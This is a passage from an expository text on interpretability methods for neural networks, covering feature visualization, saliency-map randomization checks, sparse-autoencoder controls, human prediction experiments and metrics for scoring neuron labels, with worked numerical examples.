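To see how this could happen, take a grayscale image of 10,000 pixels in which 0 is medium gray and each pixel's brightness is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the neuron's activation measure how probable an image is under this distribution. On a logarithmic scale, and leaving out a constant, the activation is

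a(x) = −½‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The highest possible value is 0, which only an image of uniform gray reaches. But in a typical noise image, the squares add up to about 10,000, so the activation is about −5,000. Halving the contrast of such an image raises the activation to −1,250, and activation maximization would continue in that direction until no noise was left.

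The gray square is the most probable single image, but a random draw will practically never look like it, because only one image has every pixel at zero, while a vast number have squared pixel values that add up to about 10,000. Huszár adds that a neuron tuned to a different kind of noise, in which neighboring pixels are similar, could have the same gray square as its best input. Anyone comparing the two neurons' synthesized images would then conclude that the neurons were duplicates.

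Huszár was commenting on a picture in *Feature Visualization* that shows a neuron's top examples beside images optimized for the same neuron. He warns that even if the two don't match, the neuron may still detect what its top examples suggest. The input that excites the neuron most may be a poor summary of the inputs it normally responds to.

It is unclear how often this happens. Trained neurons don't usually compute probabilities, and a noise detector could work differently, for example by responding most when the squares add up to exactly 10,000. Its synthesized image would then look like noise. Still, the example is a good counter to the assumption that the image represents how the neuron behaves. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, say these images encourage that assumption. They also warn against assuming that the neuron is responsible for a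 clearly defined part of the task, or that its behavior is typical of the whole network. Even a faithful image of what excites a neuron would not support either of these last two assumptions.

### Comparing synthesized images with photographs

If a synthesized image shows what a unit responds to in photographs, it should affect the rest of the network much as those photographs do. *Don't trust your eyes* tests this on an unmodified Inception-V1, using output units because each corresponds to a known class. A good image for the "cat" unit should excite roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

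They picked ten classes at random and synthesized ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Of the photographs, they used only those the network classified correctly. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the activations that two images produced in the same layer. It ranks each image's activations and measures how well the two rankings agree.

Raw correlations are hard to interpret, because even a cat and an airplane produce somewhat similar activations. The researchers therefore rescaled them for each layer:

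score = (synthesized − different) / (same − different)

Here "synthesized" is the average correlation between synthesized images and photographs of the same class, "same" is the average between photographs of the same class, and "different" is the average between photographs of different classes. If the three averages in some layer are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. A score of 1 means a synthesized cat resembles a photographed cat as closely as two photographed cats resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles a photographed cat no more closely than a photographed airplane does.

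The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The synthesized images excite the right output unit, but in most of the network's layers their activations are no more similar to those of the class than an unrelated photograph's would be.

The researchers also tested whether the synthesized images did badly simply because they were unlike the network's training images. They examined photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another much more closely than the synthesized images resembled ImageNet photographs. So either this is not the reason, or the synthesized images differ from the training images far more than photographs of new kinds of object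 do.

The low scores in the earliest layers matter least. These layers detect edges and colors, and the researchers acknowledge that a synthesized cat could reasonably differ from a photographed one in both. The low scores in the middle layers are more troubling, because people who study this network say that units there respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat. Layout may also lower the scores, because the comparison matches activations position by position and synthesized images often repeat a motif across the whole frame. But photographs of cats differ in layout too, and they still resemble one another more than the synthesized images resemble them.

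The researchers conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence directly supports a narrower claim about output units in one network and one way of synthesizing images. The evidence doesn't show that an image for a channel in a middle layer is wrong, or that MACO would fail the same test.

Even a synthesized image that passes the test can mislead. Suppose every photograph of a cow in the training data shows grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A synthesized image of a cow on grass would pass because it excites the network much as those photographs do, but it would falsely suggest that the unit detects cows.

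### What the extremes leave open

*Don't trust your eyes* includes a theorem that limits what any method of synthesizing images can guarantee, however good the method is. The theorem assumes that the optimizer works perfectly and that a person knows which inputs give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. It concerns how well she can then predict the unit's activation on other inputs.

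The following two functions show the difficulty. In both, x represents a position on a scale from 0, an image that does not excite the unit, to 1, the image that excites it most.

| x | x¹⁰ | 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both rise smoothly from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a person who sees only the extremes can't tell them apart. But a unit that follows the first barely activates until the input is very close to its ideal, while a unit that follows the second responds strongly to even a slight resemblance. At x = 0.5, their activations are about 0.001 and 0.999. If she guesses that the activation there is 0.5, she is wrong by about 0.5 in either case, and any other guess makes the error larger for one of the two.

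The proof uses a similar pair of functions made of straight segments. The first stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs, then rises to its maximum. The second rises to its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At that point, the first is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, so any single prediction misses at least one of them by at least half the range.

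The theorem generalizes this. Take any rule for turning the four facts into predictions, and any unit. There is always another possible unit with the same four facts for which the rule's largest error is at least

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2.

No rule can guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations, which requires no image. A companion theorem shows that no rule can even guarantee to predict correctly whether an activation is above or below that midpoint.

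These results hold for neural networks in general and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which never bend downward, the companion theorem still applies, but the guaranteed minimum error drops to a quarter of the range.

Stronger assumptions can remove the problem. For the toy neuron before ReLU, with the input's length limited to that of (1, 0, 1), about 1.41, the highest total is about 2.24 and the lowest about −4.24. Their midpoint, −1, is the bias. Half their difference, 3.24, divided by 1.41 gives 2.29, the length of the list of weights. The best input points in the same direction as the weights, so a person can recover all three weights and predict the total for every input. This works only because she knows that the total is a weighted sum. The activation of a unit deep inside a network depends on the input through many such sums, with a ReLU after each,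 and nobody knows the overall shape of that function in advance.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that synthesized images mislead people about typical networks. It establishes that for every unit someone interprets correctly, a different unit could exist that produces the same image and misleads them. It doesn't establish that training would ever produce such a unit. The theorem also measures error at the worst input, and a prediction that fails badly on one image could be accurate on thousands of others. In experiments, people who see synthesized images predict activations better than chance, which is compatible with the theorem.

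The researchers argue that their counterexamples are realistic in at least one respect, because the functions are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often training on real data produces such functions. Their theory predicts that units that behave more like weighted sums should be easier to interpret, and they found mixed evidence for this in 84 units of Inception-V1. Units tended to be easier for people to interpret if the gradient's direction changed less over the first few steps (a correlation of −0.36 between changes in direction and interpretability), but the straightness of the whole path showed no relationship with interpretability.

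### Using the images to find things to test

A model's owner can also alter these images with little effect on the model's accuracy. *Don't trust your eyes* therefore advises auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on the images when someone else trained the model.

It advises everyone else to explore with synthesized images and confirm by other means. It also recommends always showing these images with examples from a dataset, although that combination can mislead too. For example, the images synthesized for Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel contain a trace of flowers. That trace could be a product of the regularizer or of a single unlucky run, but it gives a person a reason to collect photographs of flowers without dogs, run them through the network and measure whether the channel responds.

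## Checking the display against random networks and human predictions

A display can look convincing and still reveal little about the unit. Two controls help catch this. One is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and make the display again. If the display hardly changes, it depends little on what the network learned. The other is to show the display to people and have them predict how the unit responds to new inputs. If they do no better than people who never saw the display, it hasn't helped them understand the unit.

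### Tracing a response back to pixels

Researchers first used random weights to check heat maps that trace a response back to input pixels. Deconvolution and gradient maps both start from one number, such as a unit's activation or a class score, and work backward through the layers. At each layer, they multiply the signal by the forward-pass weights and add up the results at each neuron in the layer below.

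The gradient and deconvolution methods differ in how they treat ReLU. The gradient method passes a signal back through a neuron only if that neuron was active on the forward pass, because a small change to an inactive neuron's input has no effect. Deconvolution passes back only positive signals, whether or not the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation passes a signal back only if it is positive and the neuron was active.

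Suppose a unit adds up the activations of three neurons, A, B and C, with weights 1, −1 and 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's total before ReLU | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Signal arriving from the unit | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Signal the gradient passes on | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Signal deconvolution passes on | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Signal guided backpropagation passes on | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution sends its strongest signal through C, which contributed nothing to the unit's activation. Guided backpropagation avoids that mistake but drops B, which lowered the activation. Its pictures tend to look cleaner than gradient maps, partly because they leave out such negative evidence.

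Grad-CAM, another popular method, combines gradients with activation maps. It takes the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each channel, which gives one weight αₖ per channel. If Aₖ is the activation map of channel k, the heat map is

ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ).

The result is coarse, since the last layer has few cells. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

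### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these methods on several networks, the largest of which was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights remained. After each stage, they remade the heat maps and compared them with the originals. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

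The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, so these methods passed. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. An engineer using either of these two methods to look for a fault in the network would have seen nearly the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything.

For two other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The other, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank baseline and the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. After randomization, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. But the signs of the values had changed, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately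 when it included the signs.

For example, if a row of four pixels is (0, 0, 5, 5) and the trained network's gradient is (1, −2, 3, 1), their product is (0, 0, 15, 5). With a random gradient of (−2, 1, −1, −3), the product is (0, 0, −5, −15). If the program plots absolute values, both maps mark the last two pixels and leave the first two black. They share this shape because the first two input pixels are zero, and only the signs and exact sizes of the other values depend on the network.

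In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new digits was no better than chance. Yet the guided backpropagation map for a zero still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, which a person could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

### Why the maps resemble edge detectors

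Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of a standard edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The detector's output closely resembled some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People usually expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline, so they may accept an edge map as an explanation.

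Even an untrained filter can produce such a map. Take a network with one arbitrary filter, (2, −3, 0.5), that slides along a row of pixels, applies ReLU and adds up the results. On the row 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, the filter's total is negative wherever the brightness is uniform, because its weights add up to −0.5. Only the window (1, 1, 5) gives a positive total, 1.5. The gradient for the whole row is therefore

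0, 0, 2, −3, 0.5, 0, 0, 0,

which marks the change in brightness and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues derive the general version for a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby windows are active, and that pattern tends to change at edges. This can't be the full explanation for deep networks, where the plain gradient did respond to randomization.

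These results also raise doubts about deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used for their pictures of units and Yosinski and colleagues used for their dog-face channel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Adebayo and colleagues with showing that deconvolution fails the test, but Adebayo and colleagues list only guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing. Earlier work that they cite provides better evidence against deconvolution. Nie and colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, deconvolution and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input whatever the weights are. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that some methods of this family are poor at distinguishing one neuron from another. This second defect is more serious for someone studying a single unit, because a picture that would look the same for the neighboring unit can't show what is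 special about this one.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. If an image shows a single digit on a black background, a good heat map for the trained network should mark the digit. A random network also responds mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can then agree even if the method describes both networks correctly.

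Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right answer was known and only part of the picture mattered. In one, they placed photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from the first group. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network marked only the espresso, while the map for a random network marked both photographs. So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But their evidence consists of example maps on purpose-built tasks. It doesn't make the method informative about an ordinary photograph of one object, where a person still can't tell the trained network's map from a random network's.

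Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object to how the change is measured. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they point out that a method that ignores the network and draws random noise would do extremely well, because two independent noise pictures are almost completely dissimilar and the map would appear to change drastically when the weights do. Gradient maps are noisy, and this alone may improve their results. When they instead covered parts of each picture with a blurred copy and measured how the network's output changed, guided backpropagation matched the changes substantially better than the gradient did.

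They also argue that a faithful map should stay somewhat similar when only some layers are randomized. If the lower layers keep their learned weights and don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomization. In networks with shortcuts around each layer, randomizing one layer may barely alter the output, so a faithful map may barely change either. These arguments are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they don't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed nearly the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer.

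Researchers still run the test but are more cautious about how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure, the structural similarity index, because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the maps from before and after. One method's maps scored about 0.99 and 1.00 on two similarity measures, where 1 means no change, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on the structural similarity index. They would therefore fail the test by the first two measures and arguably pass it by the third.

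A map that doesn't change under full randomization is therefore poor evidence about the network, at least for the kind of picture tested. Change alone doesn't make a map useful, though, as the example of pure noise shows.

### Sparse features from a network that has learned nothing

The same control is possible for sparse features, the directions that a second trained model finds in a network's activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights.

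The scoring method used a language model to describe each feature in words. A language model was then given this description and texts with certain tokens marked, and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

A random network still treats its input consistently. Each time the word "ship" appears, the network starts from the same list of numbers, and traces of that list remain in later layers. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "ship", and the description "the word 'ship'" will predict very well when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues checked this kind of explanation with another control that gave every occurrence of a word a new list of random numbers. The scores fell almost to chance.

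A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. But the features of trained and random networks did differ. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few, while in the trained ones they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. In work on chess that Heap and colleagues cite, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts don't correspond to single symbols the way many concepts correspond to words.

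A person looking at a feature's page on Neuronpedia needs to know whether the feature does more than detect a word. If all its top examples have the same token highlighted, a random network could probably have produced a feature just like it. A feature that responds to "ship", "harbor" and "anchor" in different sentences is harder to explain without learning.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the network unchanged. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used features to edit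 the model's behavior. The restricted autoencoders were not entirely random, because their unrestricted parts could adapt to the network. Even so, a sensible description of a feature doesn't show that training found the right direction for it.

The same researchers also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered more, but still fewer than half.

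### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

A display that passes a randomization test may still not be useful to a person. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured usefulness directly in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly excited a channel of Inception V1 and up to nine that produced its lowest activations. Between these sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and they had to choose the one that excited the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

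Participants performed close to chance without any example images. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with images synthesized by the method from *Feature Visualization*, and in 92 ± 2% with ordinary photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. (The margins are two standard errors.) Participants also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs than with the synthesized images.

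The 82% comes from only ten participants. In a second experiment with 23 people, the same arrangement gave 72 ± 4% for synthesized images and 91 ± 3% for photographs. The advantage of photographs therefore looks more reliable than the exact score for synthesized images. Neither experience with neural networks nor the use of channels chosen for being easy to interpret made a significant difference.

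Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They are right, but the objection still affects what the result means, because a person can match two photographs by their general appearance without working out which part of them the unit responds to.

### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph disappears

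Many of the same researchers then designed a task in which that kind of matching would not be enough. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

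The main experiment had 50 online participants for each type of example image.

| Example images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthesized | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66% to 67% |

The other two forms were photographs mixed with synthesized images, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. All the types of example image helped, but none was significantly better than the others. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores.

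People could score above 50% without example images because the photographs themselves contain clues. For example, a unit that responds strongly to a picture of a bird probably responds to the bird. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy in which the covered area was plainer. Accuracy with the synthesized images was only about 4 points higher than with these rules, which require no knowledge of the unit.

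### Why the two tasks give different impressions

Suppose a unit responds to grass, and all its top examples show dogs on grass. A person looks at them and concludes that the unit detects dogs. In the first task, she correctly picks a new photograph of a dog on a lawn over one of a car in the snow. In the second, she sees two copies of the dog photograph, one with the dog's head covered and one with a patch of grass covered, and wrongly picks the copy with the visible head.

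A rough idea of a unit is therefore enough for the first task, especially since the two photographs come from opposite ends of the unit's range. The second task requires knowing which part of a photograph matters. It can also be hard because covering either patch sometimes barely changes the activation. Participants tended to do better when the change was larger.

The starting points differ too. In the first task, synthesized images raised accuracy from about 50% to 82%, almost two thirds of the way to a perfect score. In the second, they raised it from 60% to 67%, less than a fifth of the way. The setting is a less likely explanation, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the first task online and again found that photographs helped more than synthesized images. But participants in the second task saw only strongly activating examples, while those in the first could also compare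 these with the least activating ones.

Better synthesis might improve the second result. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covering task with 174 participants, used to evaluate MACO, which changes only the phases of an image. Participants' accuracy depended significantly on the network and on the method that produced the images. The study used output units, whose meaning is already known, so its results may not carry over to units in the middle of a network.

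### Larger models and newer features

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the two-photograph task to compare 80 units from each of nine vision models of different sizes and designs. They concluded that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the comparison. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry little information about what activates the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

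Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination. If the unit's least activating examples all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. A person who succeeds this way has learned something about what suppresses the unit, but may not know what excites it. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when measured from these new baselines. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments could have used the same shortcut, so some of the 82% may reflect elimination too.

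To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues had people point instead of choose. Each participant saw a feature's MACO image, the nine photographs that activated it most strongly, and heat maps of where it responded in them. The participant then clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The researchers tested sparse features from six vision transformers. They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people across this task and a companion task that involved describing features in words.

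The score depends on the percentile p of the clicked pixel in the new photograph's heat map. If m is the percentile of the map's average value, then

score = 0.5 · p/m when p is below m, and

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average strength scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicking does not average 0.5 for every feature. If a feature responds in one small area, 80% of pixels might be weaker than average (m = 0.8). A click at the 90th percentile would then score 0.75, but random clicks would average only 0.35.

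On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 86 for a model trained on labeled photographs. Four models of about the same size, trained more broadly without labels or with captions, scored between 71 and 80. The right answers came from a heat map, which could itself be wrong, but a second method of computing the maps gave broadly the same order. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between these scores and the models' performance on standard tasks, but with only six models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

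The companion task also recorded how confident people were in their descriptions. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for pointing. So even someone who feels sure she understands a unit should test her prediction on photographs she hasn't seen.

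## Naming a unit and testing the name

A label such as "floppy ears" is a prediction as well as a summary. It implies that the unit will respond to floppy ears in new inputs and much less to other things. A person or a language model can write the label from the unit's top examples, or a program can choose one by comparing the unit's activations with concepts annotated in a dataset.

Labeling by hand is slow, and people's labels can differ from a program's. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that a person labeled "horizontal lines" and the paper's program labeled "crosswalk". Both labels fit pictures of crosswalks, but only a unit that detects horizontal lines in general should also respond to a picture of window blinds.

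### Matching a unit to a list of concepts

Network Dissection takes its labels from Broden, a collection of photographs annotated with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colors. Most of the annotations mark individual pixels. The program labels a channel as follows:

1. Run every photograph through the network and collect the channel's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
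3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels annotated as that concept.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The program adds up both counts over the dataset before dividing. If a channel's marked region has 100 pixels, the annotated dogs have 60 and the two share 40, the IoU is 40/120, or 0.33. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the program uses the one with the highest IoU.

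A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. The invented "dog detector" fired on 500 photographs, including 200 of the dataset's 1,000 pictures of dogs. If we count photographs instead of pixels, its IoU is 200/1,300, or 0.15, so it would pass easily even though most of its responses are to other things. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold did not change how networks ranked. That supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't make any unit's label more accurate.

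The threshold can also be too strict. A channel's marked region covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a color covers 20% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/20, or 0.025. Even a channel that responded only to that color would not count as a detector for it.

To check the labels, the researchers showed online raters 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. The raters judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the fifth convolutional layer, raters had agreed with earlier human labels for 194 of 256 units. For those units, a second set of raters accepted 91% of the human labels, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, the figures were 82% for human labels and 37% for automatic ones. The automatic figure was low because Broden has few suitable concepts for such simple patterns.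 These percentages exclude units that people could not label, and raters judged the labels only on strong responses.

Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 channels of the fifth layer with random mixtures that preserved all the information, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single channels in this layer therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. In BERT's final layer, by contrast, the top examples of random directions looked just as meaningful as those of neurons. One plausible reason single channels do better in AlexNet is that it applies ReLU to each channel separately, which gives them a role that mixtures don't have.

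*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical of the method. It reports that human concept regions and unit activations match by only 30%, and that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit. It adds that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

A fixed list of concepts also limits which labels a neuron can get. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user choose the concepts and use a segmentation model to mark them in the images. Their program then combines up to three concepts into a formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". They applied it to 512 neurons of an image classifier and divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on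 human annotations. Only about 21% of the area with these high activations lay inside the regions the formula described. Formulas for the lowest range had a higher IoU, about 0.21, but they aren't necessarily better labels, because activations in a low range may cover much of the image, and large regions overlap more easily.

### Explain, simulate, score

Matching works less well for language models, where a unit may respond to something like "the second half of a list" that nobody has annotated. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the labels for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps:

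1. Explain: GPT-4 reads texts along with the neuron's activations on them and writes a label.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a text.
3. Score: a program compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

In May 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for every neuron in GPT-2, with a score for each label. OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels, and when more capable models wrote the labels. Training the labeled model with a different activation function also raised scores, so a low score may be partly due to the neuron, not just its label.

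These results come from an early attempt with a model that is now several generations old. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that labels from a 2024 system by Choi and colleagues have since beaten human labels on automatic scores. The cost of labeling has also fallen. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million sparse features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

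### What a high score can hide

The usual score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations p and the actual activations a:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

Suppose a unit responds to weekend days. On the tokens "table", "green", "Monday", "Saturday" and "Sunday", its activations are (0, 0, 1, 4, 5). A language model labels it "days of the week", and the simulator therefore predicts (0, 0, 5, 5, 5). The averages are 2 and 3, so the score is

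r = 20 / √(30 · 22) ≈ 0.78.

This score is higher than most in recent research, although the label badly overstates the response to "Monday". The table compares the score with those of two other labels, and with the score from a test that leaves out "Monday".

| Label | Predictions | Score on all five tokens | Score without "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
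| Weekend days | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Sunday | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

If the test leaves out "Monday", the label that is too broad scores as well as the right one. This is likely when the test consists of the unit's top examples and some unrelated text, because weekdays are not among the top examples and rarely appear in the unrelated text. Similarly, the label "Sunday" would score very well in a test that left out "Saturday".

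The problem is worse for units that rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, always with an activation of 1, and its label applies to those 10 inputs and 90 others. The label is ten times too broad, and the correlation over the whole dataset is only 0.31. But a researcher who tests the label on the 10 firing inputs and 10 random others has a 91% chance of picking none of the 90, and she would then measure a correlation of 1. To catch the mistake, she has to look for inputs that fit the label, whether or not they activate the unit.

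*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a neuron should activate on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept in its label. For the weekend unit, the label "days of the week" fails because the unit hardly responds to "Monday", and "Sunday" fails because the unit also activates on "Saturday".

### Comparing the metrics

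Correlation and IoU are two of many ways to score a label. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) put most labeling methods into one mathematical framework and proposed two tests for the metrics. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) then studied how much data each metric needs in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their simulations, a neuron fires on 5% of inputs, and the concept in its label is either fairly common or very rare. The upper rows of the table give their settings, and the lower rows give the scores that follow from them.

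| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires, concept present | 3% of inputs | 0.09% |
| Neuron fires, concept absent | 2% | 4.91% |
| Neuron silent, concept present | 2% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy (neuron and label agree) | 96% | 95% |
| Recall (share of inputs with the concept on which the neuron fires) | 60% | 90% |
| Precision (share of firings on inputs with the concept) | 60% | 1.8% |
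| IoU | 0.43 | 0.018 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The rare concept is a very poor label, because it accounts for fewer than one in fifty of the neuron's firings. Accuracy hardly reflects this, and recall is even higher for the rare concept than for the common one. A label that applied to nothing would also have an accuracy of 95%, since the neuron doesn't fire on 95% of inputs.

Yan and colleagues drew 1,000 random datasets for each setting and measured how quickly each metric approached its true value as the datasets grew. Accuracy was fastest in both settings. For the rare concept, recall was much less reliable than precision and IoU, because only one input in a thousand contains it. Accuracy's speed is a poor reason to choose it, because the value it approaches is of little use for rarely active units.

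### How much the label depends on the sample

Yan and colleagues also derive a guarantee. A program measures how well each label on a list fits a neuron on a sample of inputs and picks the best. Because the sample is random, the winner may just have been lucky. Let n be the number of inputs, |C| the number of labels and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. For accuracy, every measured score is then within

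r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n))

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen label's true accuracy can therefore be at most 2r below that of the best label on the list.

With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and a risk of 5%, r is about 0.023, so the chosen label is at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best. IoU counts only the images on which the neuron fires or the concept is present. If the neuron fires on 5% of the images, there may be only about 500 of these, and the possible shortfall grows to about 0.21. That is large compared with the IoU of 0.04 that Network Dissection accepts. For the recall of a concept that appears in 10 images, r is 0.73, and the guarantee is practically useless.

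The guarantee also has limits that a larger sample doesn't remove. It compares the chosen label only with the best one on the list, which may be poor. It also assumes that the sample represents the inputs that matter. Yan and colleagues warn about a chest X-ray network in which a neuron supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If every X-ray with an opacity in the sample came from that hospital, "lung opacity" would fit perfectly, and adding more X-rays from the same source would not reveal the mistake.

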